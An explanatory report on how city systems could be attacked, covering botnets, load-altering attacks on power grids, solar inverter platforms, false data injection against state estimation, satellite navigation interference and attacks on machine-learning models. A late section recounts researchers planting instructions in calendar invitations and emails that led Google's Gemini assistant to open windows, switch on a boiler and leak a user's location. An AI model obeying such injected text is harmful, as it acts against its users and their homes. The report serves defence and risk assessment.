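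The threshold depends heavily on the range, and rises to about 60,000 lamps if walls cut the range to 50 metres. Real lamps are also grouped, with several in one flat, and a river or large park may separate one group from the next, so 15,000 is best treated as a rough order-of-magnitude estimate.

*Drone Hack Targets Philips Hue Lights, ZigBee* (Walsh, 2016) reported that Philips issued a security patch. Such a patch can protect a city before every lamp has it. If a city has 20,000 lamps and the worm needs 15,000 vulnerable ones to spread across it, patching a little over a quarter of the lamps, evenly distributed, would stop it. Patching early matters more than patching every lamp, because the worm replaced the lamp's software and might prevent an infected lamp from installing the patch.

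### What a botnet cannot do

An attacker can use hijacked routers, cameras, video recorders and TV boxes for little more than sending and relaying data. Someone who controls two million TV boxes cannot use them to open a valve. A flood of traffic from them might cut the small town's water tower off from its operator, but the tower would keep filling.

A hijacked device may be more useful to an intruder because of the network it is on. Kimwolf searches each infected device's local network for others to infect, and Krebs on Security reports that Kimwolf is surprisingly common in company and government networks. If a utility keeps an infected TV box on the same network as its pumps, an intruder might reach the pumps through it. The intruder would then have to find the right controller and work out what it does, and would have to repeat most of that work to attack another utility.

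An attacker who controlled enough heaters, air conditioners and car chargers could attempt a load-altering attack without breaking into a power company.

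## Could hijacked appliances and solar panels black out a power grid?

Nobody has publicly reported a load-altering attack, in which hijacked appliances switch on or off together to unbalance a grid, so the evidence on its possible effects comes from simulations. Most suggest that a large, well-run grid would cut off some customers and keep supplying the rest. A general blackout would probably require tens of millions of devices, good knowledge of the grid's weak points, or control of a large supplier's platform.

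### Why supply and demand must match

The generators in conventional power stations all turn in step, and their speed sets the frequency of the alternating current, which is 50 cycles per second (50 hertz) in Europe and 60 in North America. The grid stores almost no electricity, so generators must always produce as much as customers are using. When customers suddenly use more, the extra energy at first comes from the generators' rotation, as Soltan, Mittal and Poor explain in *BlackIoT* (2018). The generators slow down and the frequency falls. When demand suddenly drops, the generators speed up and the frequency rises.

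Heavy rotating machines resist a change of speed, and this resistance is called inertia. Engineers express it as an inertia constant, which is the number of seconds for which the machines could supply their full rated power from their stored rotation alone. The textbook relation for the first moments after a disturbance is:

rate of change of frequency = nominal frequency × imbalance ÷ (2 × inertia constant × system size)

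If a hypothetical 50-hertz, 50-gigawatt grid with an inertia constant of 4 seconds suddenly lost 1 gigawatt of generation, its frequency would start to fall at 50 × 1 ÷ (2 × 4 × 50) = 0.125 hertz per second. Halving the inertia constant to 2 seconds would double that rate to 0.25 hertz per second. Without any corrective response, the frequency would drop to 49 hertz in eight seconds in the first case and four seconds in the second.

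A gigawatt of extra demand lowers the grid's frequency just as losing a gigawatt of supply does. A million one-kilowatt air conditioners starting at once would therefore have about the same effect as the failure of a large power station.

### Reserves and automatic load shedding

Power stations start to correct an imbalance within seconds. A controller on each generator senses the drop in speed and feeds the turbine more steam, water or gas. This stops the frequency falling but usually leaves it a little low, and the operator brings in more generators over the next few minutes to restore it. Batteries respond faster, and the fastest services in Britain begin after half a second and reach full power after one second, according to *Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids* (Maksud and Lakshminarayana, 2025).

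Operators size these reserves for accidents. Under the N-1 rule, a grid must keep running normally after it loses any one component, such as a generator or a power line. Huang, Cardenas and Baldick point out in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (2019) that Texas keeps at least 2,700 megawatts in reserve because two nuclear units could stop together. The reserve also covers a sudden rise in demand of the same size, whatever its cause, so an attacker has to cause a larger disturbance than the largest accident the operator prepares for.

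If the reserves are too small, relays cut off blocks of customers to bring demand back down to supply, which is called automatic load shedding. Continental Europe starts it at 49 hertz and Britain at 48.8. Under the Texas rules that Huang and colleagues used, relays drop 5 per cent of demand at 59.3 hertz, raising the total to 15 per cent at 58.9 and 25 per cent at 58.3. Power companies choose the blocks in advance and leave out hospitals and other critical users.

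Low frequency can damage generators, so they also disconnect automatically. In Texas, they do so after two seconds at 58 hertz and immediately at 57.5. Each disconnection worsens the power shortage, and the resulting cascade can shut down the whole grid. Restarting it may take days. Load shedding is meant to stop the frequency from falling far enough to disconnect generators, and much of the debate about load-altering attacks concerns whether it would work.

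### The first simulations

Soltan and colleagues tested the effect on frequency with a nine-node model, a greatly simplified version of the grid of western North America. A node is a point where lines meet, and it may stand for a whole town. When demand rose suddenly by 30 per cent, every generator disconnected. An attacker would have needed about 90,000 air conditioners or 18,000 electric water heaters to cause that rise. These numbers are low because the model is tiny. At one kilowatt each, 90,000 air conditioners draw 90 megawatts. If that is 30 per cent of demand, the entire modelled grid carries only about 300 megawatts, less than many single power stations produce.

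In the second test, which used a model of the Polish grid at its summer peak in 2008, the danger came from overloaded lines. An operator can't steer electricity down a chosen line the way a computer network routes a message, because physics determines the flows once supply and demand are set. A 1 per cent rise in demand, equivalent to about 210,000 air conditioners, overloaded some lines. When these shut down, their power shifted to other lines. Eventually 263 lines failed and 86 per cent of demand went unmet.

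The researchers also found that an attack could do harm without causing an outage. A 5 per cent rise in demand at peak hours raised the cost of generation by 20 per cent, because the operator had to buy power from expensive reserve plants. The owner of those plants would profit. This result has held up better than the blackout results because costs can rise without any of the grid's protections failing.

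Soltan and colleagues estimated that in 2018 an attacker might already have been able to control 35 gigawatts of air conditioning through smart thermostats in North American homes. The estimate assumes that each thermostat controls two one-kilowatt units and that all of them are open to attack.

### What the protections changed

Huang and colleagues objected that the 2018 simulations left out the equipment grids use to survive such shocks. They raised demand by 15 per cent in the same nine-node model. Without load shedding, all the generators disconnected and the grid blacked out, but when relays shed 15 per cent of demand, the frequency recovered and every generator stayed on.

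They then simulated a real North American regional grid, unnamed at its operator's request, with more than 5,000 nodes and about 82 gigawatts of demand. They assumed that the hijacked devices were spread evenly across the grid and that the attacker had full control of them and switched them all at the same instant.

| Sudden change in demand | One-kilowatt air conditioners needed | What happened in the simulation |
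|---|---|---|
| Up 1 per cent | About 822,000 | Frequency fell from 60 to 59.875 hertz and no protection had to act |
| Up 10 per cent | Over 8 million | Load shedding of 5 per cent stopped the fall |
| Up 30 per cent | About 24 million | Load shedding reached 25 per cent in the worst-hit areas; parts of the grid drifted apart in frequency, but there was no blackout |
| Down 30 per cent | About 24 million | A quarter of generation disconnected, after which the frequency settled near 60 hertz |

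The Polish result surprised them most. A 1 per cent rise is smaller than the accidents that any grid under the N-1 rule must withstand, so they concluded that the modelled Polish grid did not meet the rule. The two groups also treated overloaded lines differently. Soltan and colleagues removed a line from service as soon as it exceeded its rated capacity. A real relay disconnects a line only after a delay, which is longer when the overload is mild, because a warm line only sags at first.

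Load shedding also helps against this kind of attack because it disconnects hijacked appliances along with everything else in the block. An attacker who tries to exhaust load shedding by repeating the attack loses devices each time.

The 2019 results are less reassuring than the paper's title suggests. In one test, the attacker switched the load on and then off, and the frequency overshot to 61.7 hertz. Generators on that grid disconnect at once at 61.8 hertz and after 30 seconds at 61.6. No generator disconnected immediately, but the frequency came within 0.1 hertz of that limit, and the operator would have had about 30 seconds to bring it down. Huang and colleagues also assumed that the grid obeyed the N-1 rule and that its protective devices worked. They acknowledge that badly configured protective devices have turned manageable faults into blackouts.

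That last assumption may matter more as grids become more connected. Forystek, Syrmakesis and colleagues (2025) stress in *Cyber-Physical Co-Simulation of Load Frequency Control under Load-Altering Attacks* that frequency control and load shedding can rely on messages sent over communication networks. If those networks failed during an attack, a grid could have less protection than the one in the 2019 model.

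### An attacker who knows the grid

Cardenas co-wrote both the 2019 paper and the reply to it, *MaDIoT 2.0* (Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah, 2022). The reply dropped the assumption that the attacker switches on every device everywhere. It used a standard 39-node model of the New England grid. Evenly spread attacks rarely succeeded, which agrees with the earlier finding, but an attacker who knew where and when the grid was weak caused a blackout far more often and with fewer devices.

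A power shortage can be local. Distant generators send power, but long lines lose too much of it. Ordinary load shedding also works poorly, because it cuts demand by about the same share everywhere, which is too little where the shortage is. Shekari and colleagues found that a modified scheme worked better.

Their grid is much smaller than the one in the 2019 paper, and each of its nodes represents a large area. The attacker also needs enough suitable devices in the right place, but the operator of a botnet that spreads wherever it finds a shared flaw can't choose which devices it hijacks or where they are. Like the other two groups, they started with devices that were already hijacked, so none of the three papers measures how hard hijacking them would be.

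The disagreement therefore depends on how completely a simulation includes the grid's protections and whether it assumes the attacker can concentrate the load where those protections are weakest. Goodridge, Lakshminarayana and Zocca (2023), in *Uncovering Load-Altering Attacks Against N-1 Secure Power Grids*, describe damaging attacks as so rare that researchers need special sampling methods to find them. *Analysis of Cascading Failures Due to Dynamic Load-Altering Attacks* (2023) also describes them as rare. This is reassuring if the attacker simply switches on whatever devices are available, but less so if the attacker can search as patiently as the researchers did and choose one of the rare combinations that cause damage.

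### Less inertia and more batteries

Solar panels and many wind turbines connect to the grid through electronics and contribute little or no inertia. When they supply a large share of demand, fewer conventional generators are turning, so the grid has less inertia. In *Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids under COVID-19 Low-Inertia Conditions*, Lakshminarayana, Ospina and Konstantinou (2022) used the 2020 lockdowns as a preview of such a grid. Demand fell in most American regions, and in the central region run by the Southwest Power Pool, wind and solar covered between 26 and 47 per cent of demand. On small test grids, the researchers found that an attacker could cause major frequency disturbances under such conditions. It is uncertain how far this applies to a full-sized grid, for the same reason as with the nine-node results of 2018.

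Britain's grid operator now aims to keep at least 96 gigajoules of energy in rotating machines, down from 140 in 2022, according to Maksud and Lakshminarayana. A gigajoule is one gigawatt for one second, so these figures are the inertia constant multiplied by the system size. By the textbook relation, a sudden imbalance of 1 gigawatt would change the grid's frequency by about 0.26 hertz per second at the new minimum, compared with 0.18 at the old one.

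Maksud and Lakshminarayana simulated attacks on a model of Great Britain's grid published by its operator, with about 40 gigawatts of demand. A sudden extra load of 1,027 megawatts, or 2.6 per cent of demand, lowered the frequency to 48.8 hertz and triggered load shedding. Relays cut 5 per cent of demand, and the frequency recovered to about 49.9 hertz. This was a controlled outage, as in the American study, but a much smaller attack caused it. The frequency took more than a minute and a half to fall, which suggests that the modelled grid ran out of reserves but had enough inertia. The model is based on plans from 2013 and has no batteries unless the researchers add them.

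Adding batteries raised the threshold by about as much as the batteries' capacity. With 500 megawatts of batteries, the attacker needed 1,541 megawatts, 514 more than without them. Batteries of 400 and 600 megawatts raised the threshold by about 404 and 605 megawatts. A country that replaces power stations with solar panels can recover much of the lost safety if it also installs fast batteries and keeps attackers from controlling them. Operators can also schedule generators with such attacks in mind.

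In Britain, the location of the attack made little difference to how far the frequency fell. The researchers launched the same 881-megawatt attack from five zones in turn, and although the initial rate of fall varied fourfold, the lowest frequency was 49.78 or 49.79 hertz every time. This doesn't contradict Shekari and colleagues, because frequency is roughly the same across the whole grid, whereas their attacks exploited shortages in one area that the rest of the grid could not relieve.

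Timing mattered more. When the hijacked devices switched on in three steps over five seconds, the 881-megawatt attack no longer pushed the frequency out of its normal range. The 1,541-megawatt attack still led to load shedding, but after 85 seconds instead of 28. Maksud and Lakshminarayana suggest that manufacturers build a delay into high-power devices. The delay would have to be one that software cannot switch off, since an attacker who hijacks a device may control its software.

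An attacker who gains control of batteries can also use them to disrupt the grid. In a simulation described in *From Balance to Breach* (2025), an attacker who misused only 15 per cent of a battery's maximum power could keep the frequency swinging in and out of its normal range. That range was 0.1 hertz either side of the target, so the swings were far too small to cause load shedding. But hijacking a battery also deprives the grid of its help, and the attacker can switch it from charging to discharging. For a five-kilowatt home battery, that switch changes the balance between supply and demand by ten kilowatts.

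### Home equipment that suppliers can command

A solar panel produces direct current, which an inverter converts into alternating current for the house and the grid. Most new inverters send their readings to the manufacturer's cloud platform and receive settings and software updates from it. Home batteries and car chargers often work the same way. An attacker who took over one platform could therefore control devices in many homes.

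The American security company Forescout examined products from six of the ten largest solar suppliers. Its report *SUN:DOWN* (2025) describes 46 new flaws in products from three of them, Sungrow and Growatt of China and SMA of Germany. Some would have allowed an attacker to take over whole fleets of inverters and switch them together. Forescout cites earlier research which found that an attacker would need to control 4.5 gigawatts to pull the European grid's frequency down to 49 hertz. That is less than 2 per cent of Europe's roughly 270 gigawatts of solar capacity.

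The percentage is too low for most hours of the year, because panels seldom run at full capacity and produce nothing at night. At half power, the attacker would need 9 gigawatts of capacity, or more than 3 per cent. Forescout's researchers also did not demonstrate the effect on a grid. According to SecurityWeek, they wrote that they could "hypothesize" that an attacker with a large fleet would control enough power to cause instability. In an advisory, CISA rated the Sungrow flaws as very severe but said only that an attacker could access sensitive information and possibly change it.

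The three suppliers fixed the flaws before Forescout published them. Sungrow's *Security Incident Response* says that a dedicated team investigates outside reports and follows international standards for disclosing flaws. Sungrow did not dispute the general danger, and its cybersecurity paper from that September includes a foreword by Sonia Dunlop, head of the Global Solar Council, who writes that cyber threats pose real risks to solar power (Sungrow, 2025).

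In August 2026, after the reported flaws had been repaired, DIVD's *Sungrow web portal full disclosure* (2026) reported that Dutch researchers had been able to see data from other customers' inverters through one of the company's portals. In 20 seconds they counted inverters that together were producing more than 400 megawatts. They suspected they might also have been able to change settings, but did not show it. Even if an attacker had full control of those inverters, 400 megawatts is well within what European reserves can absorb.

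European manufacturers have similar problems. Reversemode's *A Practical Analysis of Cyber-Physical Attacks Against Solar Photovoltaic Generation in Europe* (2026), which also examines how much of the 2025 Iberian blackout an attacker could reproduce, found flaws in products from Siemens, Ingeteam and Fimer. The flaws affect tens of thousands of inverters with a combined capacity of tens of gigawatts. That is very roughly a megawatt each, so most must be large inverters at solar farms rather than household ones.

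### A few companies with many gigawatts

The industry association SolarPower Europe commissioned the engineering consultancy DNV to assess the danger across the whole industry. The resulting report, *Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability* (2025), concludes that the misuse of 3 gigawatts of inverter capacity could have significant consequences for the European grid, and that more than a dozen manufacturers each control far more than that. Huawei alone shipped 114 gigawatts of inverter capacity to Europe between 2015 and 2023. DNV assumes that every manufacturer can reach 70 per cent of its inverters, which would give Huawei control of about 80 gigawatts.

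An attack would probably have to be a good deal larger than 3 gigawatts to cause load shedding. DNV chose that figure because it is the reserve that the grid of continental Europe has to hold, so an attack of that size would use up the reserve. In 2023 two French nuclear power plants stopped at the same time, removing 2.66 gigawatts, and the frequency fell only to about 49.88 hertz. DNV estimates that a cascade would take about 10 gigawatts, but says that a more precise figure would need further research. Its simulations also suggested that manipulated inverters could make the voltage swing quickly enough to disconnect other generators nearby. SolarPower Europe withheld the details because they are sensitive, so outsiders cannot check them.

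DNV made the pessimistic assumption that any remote access gave full control, including the power to stop an inverter or replace its software, because it had often found few internal barriers when it tested such systems. It considered a break-in at a manufacturer possible but difficult. The technical effort would be trivial if the manufacturer cooperated with the attackers, but DNV rated such cooperation very unlikely because other countries might take it as a declaration of war.

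Fear of deliberate access grew in May 2025, when Reuters reported that American energy officials had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese-made inverters, according to PV Tech's *‘Rogue’ devices found in Chinese solar inverters raises cybersecurity alarm in Europe* (2025). A month earlier, DNV had said that manufacturers often add a second link, such as a cellular modem, for reliability and support, and document it badly. It had found no direct evidence of an intentional back door in any inverter it tested. An attacker could still get in through an undocumented modem, whatever the manufacturer intended. PV Tech's *Is Europe ready to tackle solar cybersecurity risks* reports that China does not allow remote control of devices in its own power grid.

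Car chargers will soon offer a similar amount of power. Stoll, Pottkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Delay Attacks on the German Smart Metering Infrastructure*, studied an attacker who holds back genuine commands to household equipment, then releases many at once. They estimated that lowering the continental grid's frequency by 1 hertz would take 6.9 to 12.1 gigawatts of load, depending on demand at the time. This is 2 to 3.5 times the reserve for 2026, a ratio they took from an earlier study and did not recalculate for today's grid.

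The German rules allow a network company to limit an 11-kilowatt charger to 4.2 kilowatts, so each charger can change demand by 6.8 kilowatts. The attacker would need between 1.0 and 1.8 million of them. Stoll and colleagues estimate that up to 1.2 million German home chargers could have been running at once in April 2026, and that the figure will be 18 to 22 million by 2045. The 2026 figure is just above the lower threshold, but it assumes that 80 per cent of the chargers run at the same moment, and the attacker would have to reach nearly all of them. More than a thousand companies may operate the meters that relay the commands, although some share a service provider. By 2045 an attacker would need less than a tenth of the chargers.

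### What attackers have done so far

The known attacks on solar equipment either had aims other than causing a blackout or stopped at gaining access. SolarPower Europe counts four incidents up to October 2024. In one, in 2019, an attack on a firewall left operators temporarily unable to see 500 megawatts of renewable generation. In 2024 a pro-Russian group published stolen logins for 22 solar sites in Lithuania but did nothing more with them. The same year, criminals hijacked about 800 solar monitoring devices and used them to cover up thefts from bank accounts. The University of Pittsburgh's *Inverter-Based Security Threats to Solar Energy Resources* confirms that the hijacking did not disrupt the grid.

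The incident that came closest to interfering with a grid was caused by households, not hackers. In 2023, some Romanian households wanted to sell more electricity, so they used their installers' logins to switch off a required setting that let the utility reduce their output when the voltage was too high.

The attacks that have cut off power targeted power companies. In December 2015, intruders got into the control systems of three Ukrainian distribution companies and disconnected about 225,000 customers. A year later, another attack blacked out part of Kyiv for over an hour. The attack on Polish wind and solar farms also targeted the operators' own equipment. A group that can break into a control room has little need to hijack a million air conditioners, which may be one reason nobody has yet tried.

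## Can false data mislead a system that is working correctly?

An attacker who falsifies a controller's measurements can make it do harm without breaking into it. The only form of this that is common in real attacks is interference with satellite navigation, which has affected more than a thousand ships in a single day. The evidence for power grids, machine-learning models and AI assistants that control homes comes from calculations and tests.

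Suppose the sensor in the small town's water tower reports a low level while the tower is full. The controller keeps pumping and the tower overflows. If the sensor reports a high level while the tower is nearly empty, the pump never starts. The controller's program is intact in both cases, so checking only the program would reveal nothing wrong. A second sensor would reveal the error because the two readings would disagree. False data injection means feeding a control system wrong readings that look consistent, so the attacker also has to avoid detection by such comparisons.

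### How a grid operator checks its meters

A grid's control centre receives readings from hundreds or thousands of meters, and every reading is slightly inaccurate. Its computers calculate the state of the grid that best fits all the readings, a process engineers call state estimation. Operators use the result to judge, for example, whether the grid could survive the loss of a generator, and may change the output of other generators in response.

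In a simplified form that many engineers use, the relation between the readings and the state is:

z = Hx + e

Here z lists the meter readings, x lists the unknown quantities that describe the grid's state, and e lists the meter errors. The unknowns are usually voltage angles, and the difference in angle between two places drives power along the line that joins them. H is a table of numbers used to calculate what each meter should read in any given state. It depends on which lines are in service and on their electrical properties.

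Suppose two parallel lines carry power from a power station to a town. Each line has a meter, and a third meter measures the total. The only unknown is x, the difference in angle between the two ends. Line 1 carries 2x megawatts and line 2 carries x, so the total is 3x and H is the column (2, 1, 3). If x is 20, the true flows are 40, 20 and 60 megawatts. Each meter is wrong by one megawatt, and they read 41, 21 and 59.

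The computer chooses the x that minimises the sum of the squared differences between the actual and expected readings. If the meters are equally accurate, this estimate is (2 × 41 + 1 × 21 + 3 × 59) ÷ (2² + 1² + 3²) = 20. The remaining differences are 1, 1 and −1. The residual is their overall size, √(1² + 1² + 1²) ≈ 1.7. The control centre sets a threshold, here 5, that ordinary meter errors seldom reach, and raises an alarm if the residual exceeds it.

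### An error that leaves the residual unchanged

If an attacker adds 14 megawatts to the first meter's reading alone, the residual rises to 13.1 and sets off the alarm. The software can then find the reading that fits worst and discard it. Engineers had developed many refinements of this method, including some for several bad readings at once. In *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) showed that an attacker could evade even these refinements, which had seemed able to catch deliberate attacks as well.

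The attacker chooses a false change in the state, c, and adds Hc to the readings. If c is 10, the attacker must raise the three meter readings by 20, 10 and 30 megawatts.

| Readings | Line 1 | Line 2 | Total | Estimate of x | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 41 | 21 | 59 | 20 | 1.7 |
| One meter falsified | 55 | 21 | 59 | 22 | 13.1 |
| All three falsified to match | 61 | 31 | 89 | 30 | 1.7 |

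The residual stays at 1.7 because the estimate moves by exactly c. If x̂ is the original estimate, the new differences are (z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂, the same as before. This holds for any c, however large. The false readings describe a state the grid could be in, so checking whether they agree with one another cannot expose them.

In the example, the operator believes about 90 megawatts are flowing to the town when the true figure is 60, and may turn down a generator for no reason. A negative c is more worrying because it could make a real flow of 90 megawatts look like 60 and hide an overloaded line.

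### What the attacker would need

The attacker has to know H and control a matching set of meters. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in a longer version of the paper, call both strong requirements. H changes whenever maintenance or a fault takes a line out of service, and normally only the power company's guarded control centre has the current version. Many of the meters are inside protected substations.

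In the three-meter example, the attacker must control every meter because any change in x changes all three readings. In a large grid, each unknown affects only the meters near it. Liu and colleagues simulated a standard test grid with 300 nodes and 1,122 meters, and in most cases an attacker needed only ten meters to set one chosen unknown to a false value. The attacker needs ten specific meters, however, and someone with that much access to substations could perhaps just disconnect the lines, as the attackers in Ukraine did.

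The equation z = Hx + e is an approximation that becomes less accurate for large grids, so the effect on a real grid may be smaller. Experienced operators might also notice something odd. *Comprehensive Survey and Taxonomies of False Injection Attacks in Smart Grid* (2021) lists later studies that use more exact equations, assume an attacker with incomplete knowledge of the grid, or examine the effects on electricity prices and generator control. There appears to be no publicly known attack of this kind on a working grid's state estimation.

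### Three replies

The power company needs to protect only enough meters for their readings to determine the whole state by themselves. Any false state would then contradict at least one of those readings. In the example, one protected meter is enough. In general, the company needs at least one well-placed protected meter for each unknown. The 300-node grid has 299 unknowns, so the company would need to protect at least 299 of its 1,122 meters, or more than a quarter. That would be expensive, but much less so than protecting them all.

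Another defence is to add measurements that reach the control centre independently. Phasor measurement units, which measure voltage angles directly, are the usual candidate. Engineers first proposed adding them to detect ordinary faults in meters whose readings could not be checked against any others. They would reveal an attack only if the attacker could not falsify their readings as well.

The operator can also make H harder for an attacker to learn. Some lines have equipment that changes how easily power flows through them. Suppose the operator adjusts line 1 so that both lines share the load equally, which changes H to (1, 1, 2). With 60 megawatts flowing and the same meter errors, the readings without an attack are 31, 31 and 59. An attacker who still adds 20, 10 and 30 produces 51, 41 and 89. The residual is then 7.3, above the threshold. This works only until the attacker learns the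 new setting, so the operator has to keep changing it, and each change may move power away from its cheapest route.

### Interference with satellite navigation

The United States runs GPS, and Russia, China and Europe run similar satellite navigation systems. A receiver works out its position and the exact time from the satellites' faint radio signals. A jammer drowns out those signals with noise, while a spoofer broadcasts counterfeit ones that cause the receiver to calculate a false position. Neither attack requires breaking into a device, and one transmitter can affect every receiver within range, whoever owns it.

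The heaviest interference with shipping has been in and around the Persian Gulf. On 7 March 2026, a week after the United States attacked Iran, jamming affected more than 1,650 ships there, according to the maritime data company Windward. Some of them appeared to be on dry land. Harding (2026), in *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming*, reports that up to 1,000 ships a day were still affected in November and that shipping companies were retraining crews in traditional navigation. Before the war, in the last quarter of 2025, Windward had already counted about 6,700 affected vessels worldwide.

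False positions also spread from ship to ship. Large ships broadcast the position from their own GPS receiver by radio so that others can avoid them. In Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can’t trust their navigation screens*, an expert named Humphreys explains that when that position is false, other ships see the false location on their charts. A captain whose own receiver works correctly could therefore still not know where the surrounding ships are. Some of those ships need kilometres to slow down, and the strait is only 34 kilometres wide at its narrowest.

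The shipping association BIMCO warns in its *Industry Guidance on the Safe Management of Vessel Transit* (2026) that attackers have placed false ships on navigation screens close to a vessel's course to make it turn or change speed. This is false data injection in practice, because the navigation equipment works as designed and the crew responds sensibly to what it displays. BIMCO tells crews to rely first on radar and on what they can see, which the attacker has not falsified.

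The effect of interference on shipping is hard to separate from the effect of the war. About 138 ships a day passed through the strait in 2025. The Joint Maritime Information Center's *Update 113 to JMIC Advisory Note* (2026) puts traffic in early November at about 34 American-assisted passages a day, plus a small number of others. But attackers were also hitting tankers with projectiles, which probably gave ships a stronger reason to stay away than the interference did.

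Interference also occurs far from any battlefield. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) describes seven ships that made radio calls on the night of 29 January as they approached the port of Long Beach. In northern Europe, *140 fly ramt af jamming* (Martinsen, 2026) reports that jamming between Denmark and Britain affected 140 aircraft in November, with a Russian warship at its centre. *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves* (Katola, 2026) describes a Finnair flight that had to break off its approach to Kuopio, in Finland, and climb again before landing on time from another direction. The source of the interference over Stockholm that month is less certain. A Danish naval officer mostly suspects Russia, while an analyst thinks it came from a ship that had switched off its tracking beacon.

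The most systematic figures come from IATA, the airlines' trade association. Its *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) uses data that aircraft recorded automatically and finds that losses of the GPS signal rose from 28.1 per 1,000 flights in 2021 to 56.1 in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025. Between 2023 and 2025, recorded losses rose by 43 per cent, while reported jamming rose by 67 per cent and reported spoofing by 193 per cent (IATA, 2026). Part of this gap may exist because crews have become more willing to file reports, but the recorded figures do not yet measure spoofing separately, so they may miss some of the growth.

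Spoofing is more dangerous to an aircraft than jamming. Pilots usually notice jamming at once because their systems lose the signal, but a spoofed receiver can keep showing a believable position without any warning. IATA lists false "pull up" alarms, and the failure of real ones to sound, among the possible effects. In a significant number of cases, the receiver took more than 30 minutes to recover. IATA considers military forces the main source of deliberate interference.

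Even so, airliners have coped well, because they carry other navigation systems and can ask air traffic controllers for directions. IATA calculates a fatality risk of zero for European airlines in 2025, and for airlines based in the Middle East and North Africa in every year since 2019, although some of the worst interference is in those regions. But the backups have to stay in service, and crews need to practise using them.

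City services use satellites mainly to keep time. Phone networks set their clocks by them, and so do the phasor units that might protect a grid against false data. An error of one millisecond would shift a phasor unit's angle reading by 18 degrees on a 50-hertz grid, so a false time signal could produce false data about the grid. A good local clock can keep accurate time for a while if a jammer blocks the signal, but it offers less protection if the equipment accepts a counterfeit signal and resets the clock.

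### Models that learn from data

A machine-learning model finds patterns in past data instead of following rules that an engineer wrote. Utilities use such models to forecast demand and predict when equipment will need maintenance. Some newer industrial controllers run small models to balance loads or detect unusual behaviour, according to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA and eight other agencies, 2025).

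An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a model give the wrong answer. Small changes can have a large effect because a model combines many inputs. Suppose a model forecasts a city's electricity demand from 400 readings, and a one-unit change in any reading moves the forecast by one megawatt, up or down depending on the reading. If each reading has a random error of half a unit, most of the errors cancel out, and the forecast is typically wrong by about √400 × 0.5 = 10 megawatts. An attacker who knows the model can choose the direction of each error so that the errors all add up, which makes the forecast wrong by 400 × 0.5 = 200 megawatts, even though each reading, checked separately, looks as accurate as before.

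A forecast that is wrong by 200 megawatts would probably raise costs before it caused a power cut. The operator still measures actual demand through the day, and the reserves that cover the loss of a power station would cover this error too. The risk is greater if a model controls equipment directly and nobody checks its output against another source.

Cameras are the best-known case outside the laboratory. Researchers have put stickers on a road sign and made an image-recognition model misread it in video taken from a moving car. They had trained the model themselves and knew how it worked, so fooling an unfamiliar commercial camera would be harder. Tests on load forecasts and controllers have mostly been simulations.

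An attacker can also tamper with the data a model learns from, which specialists call data poisoning. CISA advises operators to include both methods in their assessments of likely threats. But a model's accuracy may also decline without an attack, as the plant changes and the training data goes out of date, so an operator who sees bad predictions may not be able to tell whether an attack caused them.

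### Hidden instructions to an AI assistant

The controller at the water tower reads the level only as a number, so a false reading can mislead it but cannot give it a new task. An assistant built on a large language model, by contrast, reads its user's requests, emails and calendar entries all as text, so it may treat a sentence in an email as an instruction. An attack that exploits this is called indirect prompt injection.

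*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) demonstrated 14 attacks on Google's Gemini assistants, which can control household devices and read a user's mail and calendar. The researchers placed malicious instructions in calendar invitations, emails and shared documents. When the user asked an ordinary question, such as what meetings were coming up, the assistant read the instructions and followed them. In their own homes and accounts, the researchers got Gemini to open windows, switch on a boiler and turn off lights. Other attacks deleted appointments, revealed the user's location or started a video stream.

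Nassi and colleagues rated 73 per cent of the threats they analysed as high or critical. These ratings combine the possible damage with how easy an attack would be, and do not measure how often attacks happen. They scored an open window as severe because a burglar might climb in, but a boiler or a light as only moderate. The ratings were also higher because an attacker needed little more than a laptop and the victim's email address. The researchers acknowledge that very few attacks of this kind had occurred outside research.

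Nassi and colleagues reported the problem to Google in February 2025 and gave it 90 days to respond. Google said it had added software to detect hostile text, tightened its handling of web links, and begun asking users for confirmation more often before sensitive actions. It said all users had these protections before the researchers published. The researchers estimate that such measures could reduce the risk to between very low and medium. Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed all 14 attacks on working products.

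Every home with the same assistant shared this flaw, so an attacker could have sent invitations to many households at once. But Google could change the assistant for all of them from its own servers, whereas the owner of a thousand old pump controllers has no such way to update them. Confirmation requests are probably the most dependable repair, because they still work when the assistant has been misled, as long as the user reads the question before agreeing.

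### Official guidance on AI in plants and utilities

In their 2025 principles, CISA and eight partner agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. Their main reason is that a model can invent a plausible but false answer with no attacker involved, but they also warn of prompt injection. They consider language models suitable for the business side of a utility, usually working on data that has already left the control network, and expect simpler predictive models to run closer to the machines.

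CISA and its partners advise plants to send data out to an AI system without giving it permanent access to the plant's systems. A hostile instruction might then corrupt a report, but it could not reach a pump over that link. Where AI does influence equipment, they recommend involving a person in important decisions and having conventional automation or manual control to fall back on if the AI's results become unreliable. They also advise utilities to ask suppliers which products contain AI and to insist on being able to switch it off.

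A person in the control room is only a partial safeguard against false data. In the three-meter example, an operator asked to approve a change would see three matching readings and have good reason to agree. The guidance, which is voluntary, partly addresses this by recommending that staff learn to check an AI system's output against other sensors and their own senses, for example by looking at a voltage reading or listening to a machine. It also warns that relying heavily on AI can erode the skills staff need to make such checks and run the plant by hand.

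## Can signals, maps and connected vehicles be used to stop a city's traffic?

Researchers have changed traffic lights remotely, disrupted signal software with false reports from one simulated car, and made an almost empty street look jammed on a map. Attacks like these could cause long queues at a junction or along a few streets. Stopping a whole city's traffic would probably require disabling thousands of moving cars at once, which researchers have studied only in simulations.

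### Taking control of the lights

At a traffic signal, sensors in or above the road detect waiting cars, and a controller in a roadside cabinet uses their readings and a stored timetable to decide when to change the lights. Many controllers also report by radio to a central server, which engineers can use to adjust the timings.

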